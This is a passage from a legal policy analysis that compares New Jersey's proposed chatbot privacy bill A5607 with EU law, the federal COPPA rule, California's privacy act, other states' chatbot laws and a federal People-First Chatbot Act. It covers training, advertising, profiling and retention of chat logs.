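The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI in a December 2024 opinion. The Board accepted that developing a chatbot to assist users can be a legitimate interest. Whether a company meets the other two conditions depends on facts such as whether it could build the model with less personal data, what users would reasonably expect, and whether they could easily object before training began.

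The opinion also covers two matters that the People-First template leaves open. According to the Board, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to delete the data concerned or, if necessary, the whole dataset or the model.

In the best-known court ruling on the subject, Cologne's Higher Regional Court in May 2025 refused a German consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It also gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

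The ruling offers only weak support for training on private chats. The judges examined the case provisionally, and it concerned posts that were already public, unlike what someone tells a chatbot about a hospital stay for depression.

The GDPR also has stricter rules for data about health, religion, sex life and some other sensitive subjects. A legitimate interest is not enough to use such data, so a company would usually need explicit consent to train on private chats about these subjects. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and can't separate them, the stricter rules apply to the whole block. Since people mix sensitive and ordinary subjects in conversation, a strict regulator could demand consent for a large share of chat logs.

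European law may soon become more favorable to AI companies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, as long as people have an unconditional right to object. Companies that made a proper effort to remove sensitive data from their training sets could also leave any remaining traces there. The proposal had apparently not become law by early December 2026.

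A5607 is stricter than European law on training AI with ordinary conversations, such as a request for recipes. A company in Europe can often train on these conversations unless the user opts out, while a provider in New Jersey would always need the user's clear consent. The GDPR also has no flat ban on training with minors' data, though companies must give children's interests particular weight.

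### Advertising and profiling in Europe

Under the GDPR, anyone can stop a company from using their data for direct marketing. Social networks generally need users' consent to personalize ads, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that Meta's commercial interest did not justify such ads without it. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI to personalize ads, but not in the EU.

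The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, adds two bans that apply even if the user consents. An online platform may not target ads by profiling people using sensitive data. It also may not show ads based on profiling to users it knows, with reasonable certainty, to be minors. If a user told Meta's AI about her arthritis, Meta could not use that information to choose her ads on Instagram, even if she agreed.

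These bans might not cover ads inside ChatGPT, because the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request, and a private chat is not spread to the public. The act also exempts small companies from both bans. A5607 would cover private chats and small companies, and it would protect everyday questions, such as one about lawn mowers, as fully as health questions, such as one about arthritis.

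The GDPR defines profiling more broadly than the model bill does, covering any automated evaluation of things like a person's work, finances, health, interests or behavior. But it regulates profiling rather than limiting it to what a user requests. A provider that secretly scored users' emotional dependence on its chatbot would need a legal ground, and probably explicit consent, since the score could reveal something about mental health. European users could also demand to see their scores, while A5607 would entitle users only to their chat logs.

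Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for the most serious violations. That could far exceed A5607's civil penalties for a single violation. Individuals can also sue, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that they must have suffered some damage to receive compensation, and the GDPR sets no minimum payment. A New Jersey user who met A5607's requirements would get at least $5,000.

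### The federal rule on children's data

The United States has no general federal privacy law for consumers, but a federal rule already protects many children's chats. It implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, which covers children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes.

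The rule applies to services aimed at children and to any other service that actually knows a user is under 13. These services must get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect a child's personal information. The model bill would cover more providers, because it also applies to those that should have known a user's age.

Under the amended rule, a company needs a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's information to another company, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission explained that disclosures for advertising or AI training are not integral. A parent can therefore let a nine-year-old use a homework chatbot but refuse to let its maker send the child's questions to an AI developer for training.

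The separate consent requirement does not cover training by the homework company itself. The company could include this training in its general request for parental consent, so a parent who wanted the chatbot might have to accept the training too. The model bill would forbid training on the child's questions in either case.

The COPPA rule lets companies keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes they collected it for, and never indefinitely. A two-year limit would therefore only set a maximum for young children's chats. Companies must also publish a written policy with a timetable for deletion, and parents can ask a company to delete their child's information.

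The Commission applied an earlier version of the rule to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and had not fully honored parents' deletion requests. According to the Commission, Amazon said it kept the recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The case suggests that a company cannot keep children's chats forever just because they might be useful for training.

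The federal rule also has a safety exception that New Jersey's legislators could adapt. To protect a child, a company may collect the child's name and contact details without prior consent. An exception for chatbots would have to cover the child's messages too, since the provider needs to read them to notice that the child is in danger.

Only the Federal Trade Commission and state officials can enforce COPPA, so a parent can't sue under the act itself. Federal penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

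### California's general privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which voters strengthened in 2020, mainly regulates larger businesses. It covers those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, those that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, and those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Unlike New Jersey's general privacy law, it protects people at work as well as in private life.

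The two states' existing laws have much the same gap on advertising. Californians can opt out of ads based on their activity with other businesses, but they can't opt out of a shoe ad that OpenAI matches to a question they typed into ChatGPT. They can also opt out of the sale of their data. A business needs opt-in consent to sell the data of anyone it knows to be under 16. A parent must give that consent if the child is under 13, and teenagers aged 13 or older give it themselves.

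California has no general consent requirement for training on chats. A business's use of data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purposes it collected the data for, or to another compatible purpose it has disclosed. Within limits, a business may offer customers a payment or a lower price in return for their data. The model bill would forbid such an offer for training.

An amendment that took effect in January 2025 confirmed that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of producing it. A Californian whose address came out of a chatbot therefore has a good argument for asking the company to delete it from the model. Because many unlearning methods work poorly, the company might only be able to block the chatbot from repeating the address. Users could not make the same argument under the template, because its access and retention rules concern chat logs.

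The California law also has no fixed retention period. A business must tell people how long it plans to keep each category of data, or how it will decide, and may not keep the data longer than reasonably necessary for a disclosed purpose. A chatbot company could announce that it keeps conversations until the user deletes them. That notice would be accurate but would do little for people who forget about their old chats.

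California's profiling rules generally require businesses, from January 2027, to let people opt out of automated systems that make significant decisions about them, such as whether they get a job or a home. Businesses must also assess the risks before they use personal data to train certain systems, including some that recognize emotions. The opt-out would not normally cover a hidden personality label that only changed a chatbot's tone.

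Californians can sue under the act only over certain data breaches. They can recover $100 to $750 per incident, before adjustment for inflation, or their actual damages if those are greater. A chatbot user could not sue under it merely because a company used her conversation to choose an ad.

### Other states' chatbot laws

The Future of Privacy Forum's updated tracker counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. An earlier version lists 16 enacted laws, 14 of which require some form of notice that the chatbot is not human.

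The tracker also has codes for limits on sharing chat logs for advertising and for limits on ads within conversations. Of the 16 enacted laws, only Utah's HB 452 has either code.

Giella contrasts A5607 with two better-known laws, California's SB 243 and New York's AI Companion Models Law, which focus on chatbots designed for social or emotional relationships. Those laws mainly address safety and disclosure, and would not stop a companion chatbot's provider from training on users' conversations or keeping them for years.

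Utah's law, passed in 2025, covers chatbots that offer mental health therapy or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. Its advertising rule limits the use of what a user types in the same three ways as the People-First template, and may well be the source of the template's limits. Utah exempts decisions about whether to advertise the chatbot itself, and the template gets a similar result through its definition of an advertisement.

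HB 452 also bars suppliers from selling or sharing a user's messages or identifiable health information, with limited exceptions, such as disclosure to a health care provider with the user's consent. If the chatbot advertises a product during a conversation, it must clearly identify the ad. The law does not limit training, profiling or retention. The state can seek fines of up to $2,500 per violation, but users cannot sue under the law.

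The narrow scope of Utah's rules makes them easier to justify, since few people would expect a therapy service to sell what they said. But many people discuss their mental health with general assistants. HB 452 would probably not protect a user who described her panic attacks to ChatGPT unless OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a therapist, while A5607 would protect her whichever chatbot she used.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S9051, would prohibit chatbot features that are unsafe for minors. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, providers could not offer minors simulated companionship or retain their data, and the attorney general could sue on behalf of harmed users. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in 2026.

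A ban on retention would protect a 15-year-old's privacy better than A5607, which would let a provider keep her chats for two years. But a ban could also destroy evidence. Alex Bores, who sponsored the measure in the New York Assembly, cited the death of Adam Raine, whose parents found his conversations on his phone. If a provider kept nothing, another child's parents would have only what was left on the child's device.

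Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, covers almost the opposite subjects from Utah's rules. The Future of Privacy Forum lists limits on training and on collecting or sharing data, but none on advertising. Both the attorney general and private individuals could enforce it. The North Carolina General Assembly is considering *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), which would create a licensing system for chatbots, something A5607 lacks.

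### The federal People-First Chatbot Act

The proposal closest to A5607 is a federal bill, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), which Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina sponsors in the U.S. House. It is a national version of the same template. The table compares its July 9 text with A5607, using the January template by Winters and colleagues where the official statement on A5607 is vague.

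| Subject | People-First Chatbot Act | A5607 |
|---|---|---|
| Data from outside the chat | Needs an express request and affirmative consent | The same |
| Advertising | No use of chat logs to choose or tailor ads | The same |
| Sale of chat logs | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Training | Consent from adults; none on minors' data | The same |
| Parental consent | Below 18 | Below 13 or 18, as the state chooses |
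| Profiling | Limits the use of labels | Limits both profiling and the use of labels |
| Retention | Five years, unless the law requires longer | Two years, unless the law requires longer |
| Access | Download on request | Download at any time |
| Early deletion | On request | No such right |
| Data security | Written program with a public summary | Program in proportion to the data held |
| Government demands | Need a wiretap warrant | No rule in the official statement |
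| Users' damages for data violations | Actual damages or up to $10,000 per violation | Actual damages or $5,000 per violation |

The longer retention period would help some injured users, such as an adult hurt in September 2028 by advice a chatbot gave in March 2027. The federal limit would let the provider keep that advice until March 2032, well after her deadline to sue in New Jersey. For everyone else, the longer period means three more years in which someone could gain improper access to old conversations.

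The federal right to deletion partly makes up for this, because a user who regretted a conversation could have it erased the next day. The right also covers personal data, so she could erase a label such as "anxious person" along with the chat. But the clause has no exceptions, so read literally, it would let a stalker erase his chats before his victim could seek them in a lawsuit. Foushee could fix this by adding the retention clause's exception for records that the law requires a company to keep.

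The federal text also leaves out the model bill's ban on profiling and keeps only the limit on using the resulting labels. A provider could secretly score each user's emotional dependence without breaking the profiling clause, as long as it did not use the score. Under the model bill, creating the score would be a violation unless it was for user safety. The federal approach makes violations harder to detect, because an investigator who found the scores would still have to prove that the company had used them.

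The bill limits the use of "personality or behavioral characteristic" labels created through profiling, but it defines profiling as detecting emotional vulnerability or distinct behavioral characteristics. A provider could therefore argue that it did not use profiling to create a personality label such as "introvert."

Some of Foushee's changes are clear improvements. A provider would have to keep chat logs in a usable format only if it chose to keep them, so nobody could read the access rule as a duty to save every conversation. It would have to publish only a summary of its security program, not the whole document. It could also process a minor's age, without parental consent, to turn off harmful design features. The bill still has no emergency exception for the minor's messages.

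Small businesses would benefit from the bill's narrower definition of a chatbot. It excludes programs that give only contextualized replies and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose, and programs whose answers are fully scripted. A garden shop's chatbot would be exempt if it could discuss only orders and deliveries. If it ran on a general language model and users could also get it to give advice about a divorce, the exemption might not apply. Shops would therefore have a reason to restrict their chatbots, which would also reduce the number of intimate conversations they had to protect.

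If a chatbot that met the definition handled customer service, the business would have to disclose at the start that the chatbot was not human and, on request, immediately transfer the customer to a person in the United States. A5607's official statement mentions no such duty. Complying with it could cost a small shop more than any of the rules on data.

Ordinary federal damages would be up to $10,000 per violation, while A5607 would entitle successful users to at least $5,000 each, so a federal judge could award less than New Jersey's minimum. If a provider used 100,000 people's chats to choose ads and a court counted one violation for each person, the federal maximum would be $1 billion in ordinary damages, but a judge could award $50 each, for a total of $5 million. For willful or knowing violations, a federal judge could raise the award to as much as five times the ordinary amount.

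Foushee's bill would leave in place any state law that is at least as protective of users. New Jersey could therefore keep its two-year limit, and users in the state could also rely on the federal right to deletion. The wording leaves some doubt about whether courts should compare whole laws or individual rules. If they compared whole laws, a company might argue that A5607 is less protective because it has no warrant rule. Comparing individual rules makes more sense and would let users benefit from the stricter rule on each subject.

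### Where A5607 is stricter and where it is looser

A5607's two-year limit is stricter than the federal proposal's five years, and none of the enacted laws compared here sets a fixed period for ordinary chats. Its advertising rule is also unusually strict. Utah has a similar rule for therapy chatbots, and the EU bans certain targeted ads on platforms, but neither covers every conversation with a general assistant. New Jersey would also require consent to train on ordinary chats, which California generally does not, while European companies can often rely on legitimate interests instead.

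The bill gives users less control than California and EU law do over the data a company already holds. People in California and the EU can see and delete both their chats and a company's inferences about them, with some exceptions. European regulators also have clearer power to act against a model trained on unlawfully used data. New Jersey's legislators could add both protections without weakening the rest of the bill.

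The rule on data from outside the conversation has no close counterpart in these enacted laws. The nearest is in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies, such as Meta and Google, to get consent before combining personal data from one of their main services with data from another. In Europe, Meta could ask a user once for permission to feed her Instagram likes to a chatbot, while under A5607 it would need both her consent and an express request that made those likes necessary.

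The table includes the rules whose position on all four subjects is reasonably clear.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Status | Advertising | Training | Profiling | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, A5607 | Proposed | No use of chat logs to choose or tailor ads | Consent from adults; none on minors' data | Only as far as an express request requires | Two years, unless the law requires longer |
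| United States, People-First Chatbot Act | Proposed | Same as A5607 | Same as A5607 | Limits the use of labels only | Five years, unless the law requires longer |
| European Union, GDPR and Digital Services Act | Enacted | Consent generally needed for personalized ads; platforms may not target ads with sensitive data | Consent or legitimate interests; stricter for sensitive data | Needs a legal ground; stricter for sensitive data | As long as the purpose requires |
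| United States, COPPA rule for children under 13 | Enacted | Parental consent for targeted ads | Parental consent; separate consent for disclosure to other companies | No separate consent rule | As long as reasonably necessary, never indefinitely |
| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Enacted | Opt-out for ads based on activity with other businesses | No general consent rule | Opt-out for significant decisions from 2027 | As long as reasonably necessary for a disclosed purpose |
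| Utah, HB 452 for mental health chatbots | Enacted | No use of messages to choose or tailor ads | No rule | No rule | No rule |
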